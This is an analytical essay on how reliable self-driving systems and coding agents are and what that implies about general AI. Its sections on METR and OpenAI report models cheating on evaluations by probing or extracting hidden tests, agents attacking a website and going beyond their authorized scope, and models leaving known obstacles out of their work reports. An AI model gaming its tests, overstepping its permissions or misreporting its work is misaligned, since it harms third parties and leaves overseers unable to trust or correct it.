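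The other cases give the missing-ability view less support. Waymo's engineers introduced the original school-bus fault in an update and could trace it to a particular change. A better memory for instructions alone would probably have fixed the hand-signal fault. Traffic breaks are rare enough that the software may have had few examples to learn from. The failures also involve perception, memory, understanding intentions and weighing dangers, so no single missing ability explains all of them.

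If the cars lack one broad ability, it is most likely the ability to understand why people do what they do. A driver can usually avoid hitting a bus or patrol car by predicting where it will move in the next few seconds. But sometimes the driver also needs to know that the bus has stopped for a child, or that the patrol car is holding back traffic so that someone can walk onto the road. Lacking this ability would explain the failures with the traffic break and the school buses well, and those with the closed lanes partly. It would explain the flood poorly, because dealing with floodwater doesn't require understanding people.

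These cases are much stronger evidence against a single scale of driving ability. An ordinary learner would stay behind a row of weaving patrol cars and would remember an officer's signal after a truck had passed. The same learner would probably crash far more often than a Waymo in city traffic. Since the learner is better at one part of driving and the robotaxi at another, whether AI appears to have reached the level that driving requires depends on which part is tested.

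## Whether more general AI models make better drivers

If driving depends on general intelligence, cars should make fewer mistakes in rare situations when engineers build their software on a more general AI model. Waymo and the chipmaker Nvidia now build on vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text before they learn to drive. Such a model may identify a burning car as dangerous even if no car in the fleet has ever encountered one.

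Comparing driving systems built on more and less general models is the most direct test of the idea, because engineers can change how general the model is without changing the rest of the car. Ideally, they would train two copies of a driving system on the same driving data, one starting from a general model and the other from scratch, and compare their failures in unfamiliar situations. The two companies have published experiments that cover parts of this comparison.

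### From camera images to a path

At Waymo, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, turned a small version of Google's Gemini into a driving model. It works like this:

1. Cameras around the car supply images. A navigation system adds an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions go in as text.
2. The model can write out its reasoning, which covers the scene, the objects that matter, what those objects are doing and a decision such as "keep speed, then brake".
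3. The model writes the car's positions over the next few seconds as pairs of numbers.
4. Other software converts those positions into steering and acceleration.

Software generated all the explanations for the second step. Existing perception software picked out the important objects, Gemini described them, and a simple rule derived the decision from how the human driver's speed changed afterwards.

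Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a similar system. Its language model writes a short explanation linking a decision to its cause, such as waiting at a stop sign because other cars are crossing. A separate component then generates the path, since writing every position as text would take too long.

Waymo's robotaxi software has a fast part and a slow part, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The fast part combines cameras, lidar and radar to locate objects. The slow part is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and its own driving data. Waymo's 2026 slides list the slow part's outputs as text, including reasons, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the scene. A third part uses both parts' outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. If a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear,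 the fast part may find room to pass while the slow part signals that the car should turn around.

### What an open-loop test leaves out

Most published results come from open-loop tests, in which the model's predictions don't affect what happens on the road. The model gets part of a recorded drive and predicts where the car will go next, and researchers measure how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took.

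An open-loop test therefore misses mistakes that build up. Suppose a model steers 20 centimeters too far towards the curb every second. After five seconds on a real road, the car would be a meter off course, where its position may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In an open-loop test, the model starts each prediction from the human driver's position, so it never has to recover from its earlier mistakes.

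The score also penalizes errors of the same size equally, though being half a meter off is harmless on an empty road and may be fatal beside a cyclist. A model that passes an obstacle on the left loses points if the human passed it on the right. Some tests reduce this problem by scoring only the best of six paths the model proposes, but a car can follow only one path.

In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and its actions affect what happens next. This is closer to real driving, but in Nvidia's simulator the other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so other cars won't brake to let it in.

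### What general training and reasoning add

The table shows how the average error in open-loop tests changed. The tests covered different time spans, from three to about six seconds ahead, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

| Change to the model | Drives used for the test | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA starts from Gemini instead of from scratch | nuScenes, a public dataset | 0.37 m | 0.32 m (14% lower) |
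| EMMA gets about 200,000 more hours of driving data | Waymo's | 0.68 m | 0.61 m (10% lower) |
| EMMA gets reasoning but not the extra data | Waymo's | 0.68 m | 0.66 m (2% lower) |
| EMMA gets reasoning as well as the extra data | Waymo's | 0.61 m | 0.54 m (11% lower) |
| Alpamayo-R1 gets reasoning | Nvidia's ordinary drives | 0.83 m | 0.79 m (5% lower) |
| Alpamayo-R1 gets reasoning | Nvidia's difficult drives | 0.99 m | 0.87 m (13% lower) |

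The first row is the closest to the ideal experiment, since only the starting point changed. But nuScenes is a poor test of understanding because, as Hwang and colleagues point out, a model can solve many of its scenes by extending the car's past motion. Ego-MLP, a simple network that gets no camera images, had an error of 0.35 meters, lower than EMMA's when EMMA started from scratch. A model that starts from scratch must also learn to write coordinates as text from only about 19,000 training examples. Some of Gemini's advantage may therefore come from practice with text rather than knowledge of the world.

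General training didn't make up for a lack of driving data either. After training on 572 hours of Waymo's public recordings, EMMA had an error of 0.68 meters at five seconds, compared with 0.63 for Wayformer, a specialized Waymo model. EMMA overtook Wayformer only with the extra driving data, which Wayformer didn't get. The comparison somewhat favors Wayformer, because it had accurate positions from lidar and a human-prepared map, while EMMA had to work from camera images.

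Reasoning clearly helps in these tests, though perhaps not because the model reasons before choosing a path. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when EMMA wrote its path first and its reasons afterwards. The benefit may come from training on explanations, which direct the model towards the objects that matter. In a further test on Waymo's drives, reasoning cut the error by 6.7%. Stating the decision cut it by 3.0% and naming the important objects by 1.5%, while describing the scene, the part most like general understanding, gave no improvement by itself.

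Nvidia's last two rows are better evidence that general reasoning matters for rare situations. The improvement was about three times as large in meters on difficult drives as on ordinary ones, which is what the missing-ability view predicts. But about half of the improvement also appeared when the model learned only to name its maneuvers, not to explain them. Nvidia also describes the difficult drives as seeming to require complex reasoning, so they may not represent rare situations in general.

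The closed-loop results are weaker. Nvidia simulated 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 17% of them without reasoning and 11% with it, a reduction of about 35%, or 0.2 nines. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction, but the difference is roughly one scene. When the researchers excluded close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the average distance between failures barely rose with reasoning, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometers.

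Another of Nvidia's experiments shows that a model can get better at explaining driving without getting better at driving. The researchers first rewarded the model only for good explanations, graded by another AI model on a scale from 0 to 5. Its average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but its path error grew slightly, and the share of paths that matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following its explanations, the share of matching paths rose to 85% and the error fell. Close encounters fell most, from 6.2% to 3.7%, when they rewarded safe paths as well. Whatever general intelligence the explanations reflect, it did little to improve the model's driving until the researchers also trained the model to act on them.

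Most of these comparisons used a version of the model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which is tiny for a language model. Nvidia also tried larger general-purpose models, and going from half a billion parameters to seven billion lowered the open-loop error by 11%. The improvement was gradual, with no sign of a level at which the car suddenly becomes able to drive. These tests covered ordinary drives, though, so they could have missed a sharp improvement in rare situations.

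### More computing power and more data

Driving models can also improve with no general training at all. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on nearly 450,000 hours of human driving. Each model received the positions and speeds of nearby road users over five seconds, along with lane lines and traffic lights. It then had to predict how up to eight of them, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds. The error followed this curve:

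error = a × C^b + constant

C is the amount of computation used in training, and b is negative. If b were −0.3, for example, ten times as much computation would halve the first term. The constant is the error that would remain no matter how large C became.

The researchers then let the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and the number of failures followed a similar curve. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. Earlier studies had found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving poorly, but they compared models with different designs, whereas these models differed mainly in size. An open-loop gain is therefore more trustworthy when it comes from enlarging a model than when it comes from switching to a different design. The researchers caution that their closed-loop results cover too small a range of computing power to establish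 a scaling law.

The curve counts all failures together, so we can learn almost nothing from it about rare events. As in the ceiling model, the total can fall a long way while the car still fails every rare scene. Baniodeh and colleagues chose their simulated scenes to be interesting and varied but didn't plot the rarest ones separately.

The models' inputs also limited what scaling could achieve. The models represented a police officer as a moving box with a position and a speed, so they received no information about hand signals and could not have learned to obey them with any amount of computing power.

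The constant has likely causes other than a missing ability, although a missing ability would produce a similar ceiling. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Even a perfect driver would therefore sometimes be counted as failing because it waited for a gap that the human took. The paper suggests that the simple inputs, limited data and overlap between training examples all contributed to the constant in the prediction error.

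One of their findings suggests that ordinary driving needs little general knowledge. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. They suggest that this is because driving relies less on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning. But they note that most of the data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight. Knowledge could therefore matter a great deal in rare scenes without much affecting the average.

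It isn't clear how much further driving data alone can take these systems. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA was still improving when they trained it on their full dataset of 24 million scenes. Nvidia found that increasing the training data from 100,000 video clips to 500,000 reduced the error by 13%, but increasing it from 500,000 to two million reduced the error by less than 1%. Nvidia kept the number of training steps fixed and used its smallest model, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might have learned more from the extra clips. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that reported significant gains from including more rare scenes. If that holds generally, the kind of scenes a company collects may matter more than the number.

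### What fits in a car

A more general model is usually larger and slower, but a car has little time to react. A version of EMMA that Hwang and colleagues optimized for speed, partly by removing the reasoning, makes three decisions a second. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels about six meters between decisions. Nvidia reports a response time of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed would travel less than two meters.

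Slow reasoning could help when a row of cones or a police traffic break is visible several seconds ahead, but not when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. Waymo's division between fast and slow parts suits both cases. EMMA is also limited to four video frames, so it would probably lose an officer's signal soon after a truck blocked its view.

In a process called distillation, Waymo and Nvidia use their largest models as teachers and train smaller models to imitate them. Only the smaller models run in the car. Alpamayo 1, which Nvidia released in January 2026, has about ten billion parameters and needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Nvidia. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes it as a teacher from which carmakers can build their own systems. A smaller model trained mostly on common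 scenes may imitate the teacher well in those scenes but fail to learn how it handles rare ones. Improvements measured in the teacher therefore need to be checked again in the model that runs in the car.

Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that the successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters and covers the car's full surroundings instead of only the view ahead. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reports that it was released on 4 August 2026 under a license that allows commercial use. Nvidia claims that the larger model handles unusual situations better, which carmakers can now test on their own recordings.

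### Evidence from public roads

Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 drove successfully in a city, which is evidence of capability but not of reliability.

Waymo has far more experience on public roads, but its December 2025 post doesn't give failure rates with and without the vision-language model. In August 2026, Waymo (2026) still presented such models as its way of handling complex, rare scenes. Its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes that year. If they were using this design, it wasn't enough to prevent those mistakes. The vision-language model may have misread the closures, or the path-planning software may have given its signal too little weight. Waymo could find out by replaying the closures with the model switched on and off.

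Waymo doesn't expect a better model alone to be enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," or make things up. Waymo has an interest in this view, because a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up. But its engineers also act on it by having separate software in each car check the path that the AI model proposes.

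### General models without driving lessons

All the systems above learned from large amounts of driving data, so even perfect driving wouldn't show that general intelligence alone is enough to drive well. A purer test is to give driving scenes to general chat models that have had no special training in driving.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, includes an impressive demonstration in which a vision-language model answers whether a car may park in a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m. Reading a parking sign is useful, but a driver can take several seconds to do it, and a wrong answer rarely hurts anyone.

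*Alpamayo-R1* reports that Nvidia's seven-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason outscored all the other models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, on LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving videos. Cosmos-Reason was trained on questions about the physical world, some of them about driving, which suggests that training for a task can help more than broad ability. But GPT-4V dates from 2023, and today's general models are much stronger.

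Newer chat models may be better at judging driving than at doing it. Nvidia had GPT-5 check explanations of driving scenes by answering true-or-false questions, such as whether the stated cause was present. Its answers matched human reviewers' answers 92% of the time. But the researchers argue that general reasoning models may struggle to produce such explanations themselves, because they have little experience of acting in the physical world. Ordinary vision-language models also typically process images one at a time, while a driver has to combine several views and follow how they change. A chat model could understand a photograph of a traffic break and still be unable to keep a car in its lane during one.

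## How reliable coding agents are at work

Coding agents run on general language models, which AI companies train more heavily for software than for most other work. If broad ability brought reliability, these agents should make few mistakes by now. The number of mistakes they make depends a lot on who sets the tasks and what counts as success.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurement of what these agents can do. METR sets the length of each task by timing professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and averaging the times of those who succeed. The professionals had up to eight hours and earned extra for speed or success, according to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

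The table combines METR's January 2026 estimates with two later ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
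| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The horizon grew roughly 200-fold in just under three years, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. A March 2026 correction by METR lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR uses. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the earlier set and 55% longer on the set METR has used since January.

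Success half the time is a low standard for work. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original results for GPT-5, in which its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. It still fails one task in five at that length, so it hasn't reached the first nine of reliability (90%).

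The growth in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so it probably underestimates how long the harder tasks take people.

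Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The table thus overstates the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet relative to later progress.

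### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Of its 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and had estimated the lengths of the other 26. The strongest models also completed most of the tasks, which left few failures for estimating where their success rate drops to 50%. If a model fails only a handful of long tasks, one more failure can change its horizon by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

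When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

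| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none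 of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Long horizons on such tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that nobody can check quickly.

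### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

For years, AI companies advertised their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent reads a description of each problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could pass by remembering the published solutions. Once most models could solve the problems with fair tests, a higher score no longer meant that a model was better at programming. The research group Epoch AI rated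 the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Even fair tests can miss much of what programmers care about. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide which changes are added to a project's main code, rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to the code's quality or said it broke the project's conventions. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

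An agent that passes the tests 80% of the time may produce a change that maintainers would accept without revision only 40% of the time. The changes they reject aren't necessarily broken. Maintainers also reject code written by people, and an agent can often fix a problem once someone points it out.

### What happens to developers' output

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the amount of work the developers merged about doubled, while revert rates stayed flat. Developers revert a change by removing it after it has been merged, usually because it caused trouble. If agents had added a lot of bad code to these projects, developers should have reverted a larger share of changes.

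But if the revert rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. A team that used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two might, with agents, merge 200 and revert four. Each change is as reliable as before, but users run into problems twice as often. Revert rates also leave out bad code that nobody has noticed, or that someone later fixed without reverting the change. And they reflect the combined work of developers and agents, since a developer may have corrected or thrown away much of an agent's work before merging the rest.

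Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the 180% figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Unreliable code could cause this gap, because people have to spend longer reviewing and repairing it. Or coding may never have been the main thing holding releases back, since someone still has to decide what users need and whether the new version is ready. Release figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

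METR's randomized trial of early 2025 measured speed more directly. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

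That result describes tools from when the best horizons were about an hour. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes newer data. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the true effect could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, which could easily be chance. METR thought these estimates probably understated the speedup, because some developers wouldn't take part, or held back certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. Developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but the trial can no longer show by how much.

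### What the laboratories report about their own agents

AI laboratories can track their agents' work on real assignments in more detail than outsiders can. But the figures they publish are self-reported, and the companies have products to sell.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If the agents had succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

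OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success keeps changing with task length as it does between the two October figures, these agents would complete half of the tasks that take a person a little over two hours. By March, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the same measure on METR's tasks.

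The agents' success also depends on the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, 35% of those to start a training run, and 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a run mostly means noticing when something goes wrong, while code that serves users has to work with many other systems. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that an agent's work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

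Part of the improvement since March may come from a change in the tasks rather than better agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which work they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. But if they began delegating harder tasks, the success rate would understate the agents' progress.

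Naam considers figures like these a better guide than benchmarks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous assignments and broken tools. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

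Naam is right that reliability on benchmarks doesn't carry over to a workplace, but some of the gap comes from whose working time is counted. METR's human times come from people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's researchers are that fast, a task that takes them 16 minutes would take two hours and 40 minutes by METR's measure, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The projected horizons are also about six and nine hours, longer than any 80% horizon METR had measured by March. The remaining gap probably reflects how much messier real assignments are. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which a colleague's request often lacks.

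### Why software can tolerate more failures than driving

Coding agents can be useful even when they fail at more than half of their tasks, because most of their failures do little harm. A car with that failure rate would be useless. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's agent usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a small survey at the company, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

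Coding agents can correct many of their mistakes before anyone depends on their work. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Tests catch many of the remaining errors.

Software also allows repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a check always tells correct results from incorrect ones. Three attempts all fail 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so the agent delivers a correct result 97.3% of the time. Each extra attempt cuts the failure rate to 30% of what it was. About two extra attempts therefore add a nine to the agent's reliability, as in going from 90% to 99%, while adding a nine to a driving system's reliability takes years of engineering.

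The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the check accepts every correct attempt but also one in five wrong attempts. Each attempt then has a 70% chance of being right, a 6% chance of being wrong but accepted, and a 24% chance of leading to another try. Or suppose the check is perfect but failures are correlated, so that out of 100 tasks, the agent always succeeds on 60, never on 20, and half the time on the remaining 20. It still succeeds on 70% of first attempts.

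| | Correct after one attempt | After three | After unlimited attempts | Wrong work accepted after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check, independent attempts | 70% | 97.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Imperfect check | 70% | 90.8% | 92.1% | 7.8% |
| Correlated failures | 70% | 77.5% | 80% | 0% |
| Imperfect check and correlated failures | 70% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 12.9% |

In the last row, the extra attempts do more harm than good. They raise correct results by 5.6 percentage points, but they also raise wrong results that pass the check from 6% to 12.9%. When the agent can't do a task, each further attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass.

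Real agents have both problems. GPT-5 failed about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon on every attempt, so retrying those tasks would not have helped. And if maintainers would reject half of the code that passes the tests, an agent that retries until the tests pass may still deliver an unacceptable change half the time. Sol's cheating is worse than a random gap in the tests, because a model that looks for weaknesses in its tests can find one even when honest mistakes would rarely get past them.

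A person can provide a better check, but it takes time. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time on tasks that take a developer two hours, and the developer does the task personally whenever the agent fails. If judging the result takes 20 minutes, the average time is 20 + 0.54 × 120, or about 85 minutes, which saves 35 minutes. If judging takes an hour, the average is about 125 minutes, which is slower than working without the agent. Whether the same agent helps a developer can therefore depend on how easy the work is to check, which may partly explain the result of METR's first trial.

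Review also becomes harder as people run more agents. Infobae reports that each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 workdays of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as the agents' work, it would fill more than half of the researcher's workday. People are then tempted to check less, which lets more of the agents' mistakes reach users.

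The third advantage of software is that people can undo many changes. Developers keep earlier versions of their code and can often restore one within minutes. They can also release a change to 1% of users first and watch for complaints. A robotaxi company can withdraw bad software from its fleet, but it can't undo a collision that has already happened.

These safeguards matter for the claim that each task has a minimum level of intelligence. The success rate an agent needs depends on how good the tests are, how long review takes and whether a mistake can be undone. A company that writes better tests can start using an agent it had found too unreliable, even though the agent is no more intelligent.

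### Where mistakes in software are expensive

Karpathy, who described the march of nines, thinks failures in production code, the software people depend on, do serious harm, as they do in driving. This is true of some production code. Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't make leaked medical records private again, and a faulty payment system may send thousands of transfers before anyone notices.

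His argument applies much less to a prototype or a chart for internal use, where a failure wastes a few minutes. Even for a payment system, engineers can test and review a change for weeks before release, so the agent's first draft doesn't need the many nines of reliability that the finished product does. But tests and reviewers can miss the same mistake. If the person who wrote the specification forgot that some customers have two accounts, the tests may leave out that case, and a reviewer working from the same specification may not think of it.

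Many agents can run commands, delete files and connect to other systems as well as write code, so they can do damage before anyone reviews their work for release. An agent that can't complete a task within its permissions may look for a way around them.

After its agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But a capable model can still be unreliable. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

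OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For a coding agent, such an omission can be as serious as a bug. A developer supervising several agents relies on their reports to decide what to inspect, and will probably skip work that an agent wrongly describes as finished.

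## What success or failure at one task says about another

Driverless cars have often served as evidence that human-level AI is far away, and coding agents now serve as evidence that it is close. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), made the pessimistic case in three steps:

1. An AI with all of a person's abilities could drive a car.
2. AI won't be able to drive as people do for another 30 to 50 years.
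3. An AI with all of a person's abilities is therefore at least that far away.

He took the figure in step 2 from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then co-founded the start-up Aurora.

### If a general intelligence could drive

Brooks treats step 1 as true by definition. When a reader asked whether an AGI would be able to drive, he answered that a system that can't do what people can learn to do isn't general. He corrected readers who thought he was claiming that driving needs AGI. His argument therefore assumes only the safest part of the transfer claim, which is that a system that fails at one human task can't do all of them. It doesn't depend on the one-scale claim or the threshold claim.

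But Brooks also made the stronger claim that eighteen experts, whose dates for AGI averaged about 2099, were wildly optimistic. Urmson's figure gives 2049 to 2069 for driving, so the experts already expected AGI 30 to 50 years after that. To argue that even 2099 is too soon, Brooks has to put driving and general intelligence on one scale, each with its own minimum level, and judge the distance between them. He wrote that he believed driving was a very low bound, but he didn't measure that distance.

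Step 2 is the weak point of the shorter argument. Urmson was forecasting how long engineers would take to get driverless cars onto the roads. If other research produced a general AI in 2035, it could drive in 2035, and step 2 would be false. Because AGI includes the ability to drive, anyone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 must give AI at least a 20% chance of being able to drive by then. Someone whose estimates conflict can lower the one for AGI, as Brooks does, or raise the one for driving, and Brooks's argument doesn't show which to change.

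"Driving" also means different things in different steps. Step 1 is about the ability to drive, but Urmson's 30 to 50 years was an estimate of how long driverless cars would take to spread, which also depends on factories, permits and prices. An AI could be able to drive decades before driverless cars are widespread, so AGI could arrive in between without contradicting step 1.

### Why there was no robotaxi to hail

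Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, made a similar argument using probability. Driving seems too narrow to require AGI, so AI should master it fairly early on the way there. But in 2023 no company had reached Level 5, the ability to drive anywhere a person could. Bouchard asked how likely it was that driving would still be unsolved if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035.

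This inference depends on both the one-scale claim and the threshold claim, with driving's minimum well below AGI's. It also depends on an assumption about how fast AI moves from driving's minimum to AGI's. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and thinks driving had a 95% chance of being unsolved in 2023 if AGI isn't coming by 2035.

| Chance of driving being unsolved in 2023 if AGI arrives by 2035 | Revised chance of AGI by 2035 |
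|---|---|
| 90% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

The absence of robotaxis is strong evidence only for people who were already confident that driving would come many years before AGI. Steven Byrnes, replying to Bouchard, gave a good reason to doubt that it would. In 2011, neural networks were a minor area of AI research, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that changed this, hadn't appeared. So AI didn't need to be close to AGI in 2023 to reach it within twelve years, by 2035. This argument gives less support to someone who expected AGI by 2027.

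Bouchard listed six ways the argument could fail. Bouchard thought the most plausible was that the computer in a car can run only a small model, while a language model can fill a data center, and found a shortage of driving data fairly implausible because Tesla had so much.

The point about computers came from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued earlier that year in *AGI is easier than robotaxis* that AGI might well come first. By AGI he meant a program that beats the best people at every important task a remote worker does, and by robotaxis he meant cars that together give at least a million ordinary rides a day with no human supervisor ready to take over. He estimated that making Tesla's driving model ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of each car. He also argued that a robotaxi's mistakes can kill, whereas a remote worker can usually fix a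 mistake or apologize for it. He expected regulators to hold back robotaxis more than AGI.

Kokotajlo saw that the number of skills might weaken his argument, since remote work surely takes more skills than driving. Suppose driving takes 3 skills and remote work takes 30 others, and each of the 33 is equally likely to be the last that AI acquires. AI would then master driving after remote work only 9% of the time. For AGI to be more likely to arrive before self-driving, AI has to be unusually slow to acquire driving's few skills. His points about computers and safety are reasons to expect that, but they concern the conditions of driving more than the intelligence it takes.

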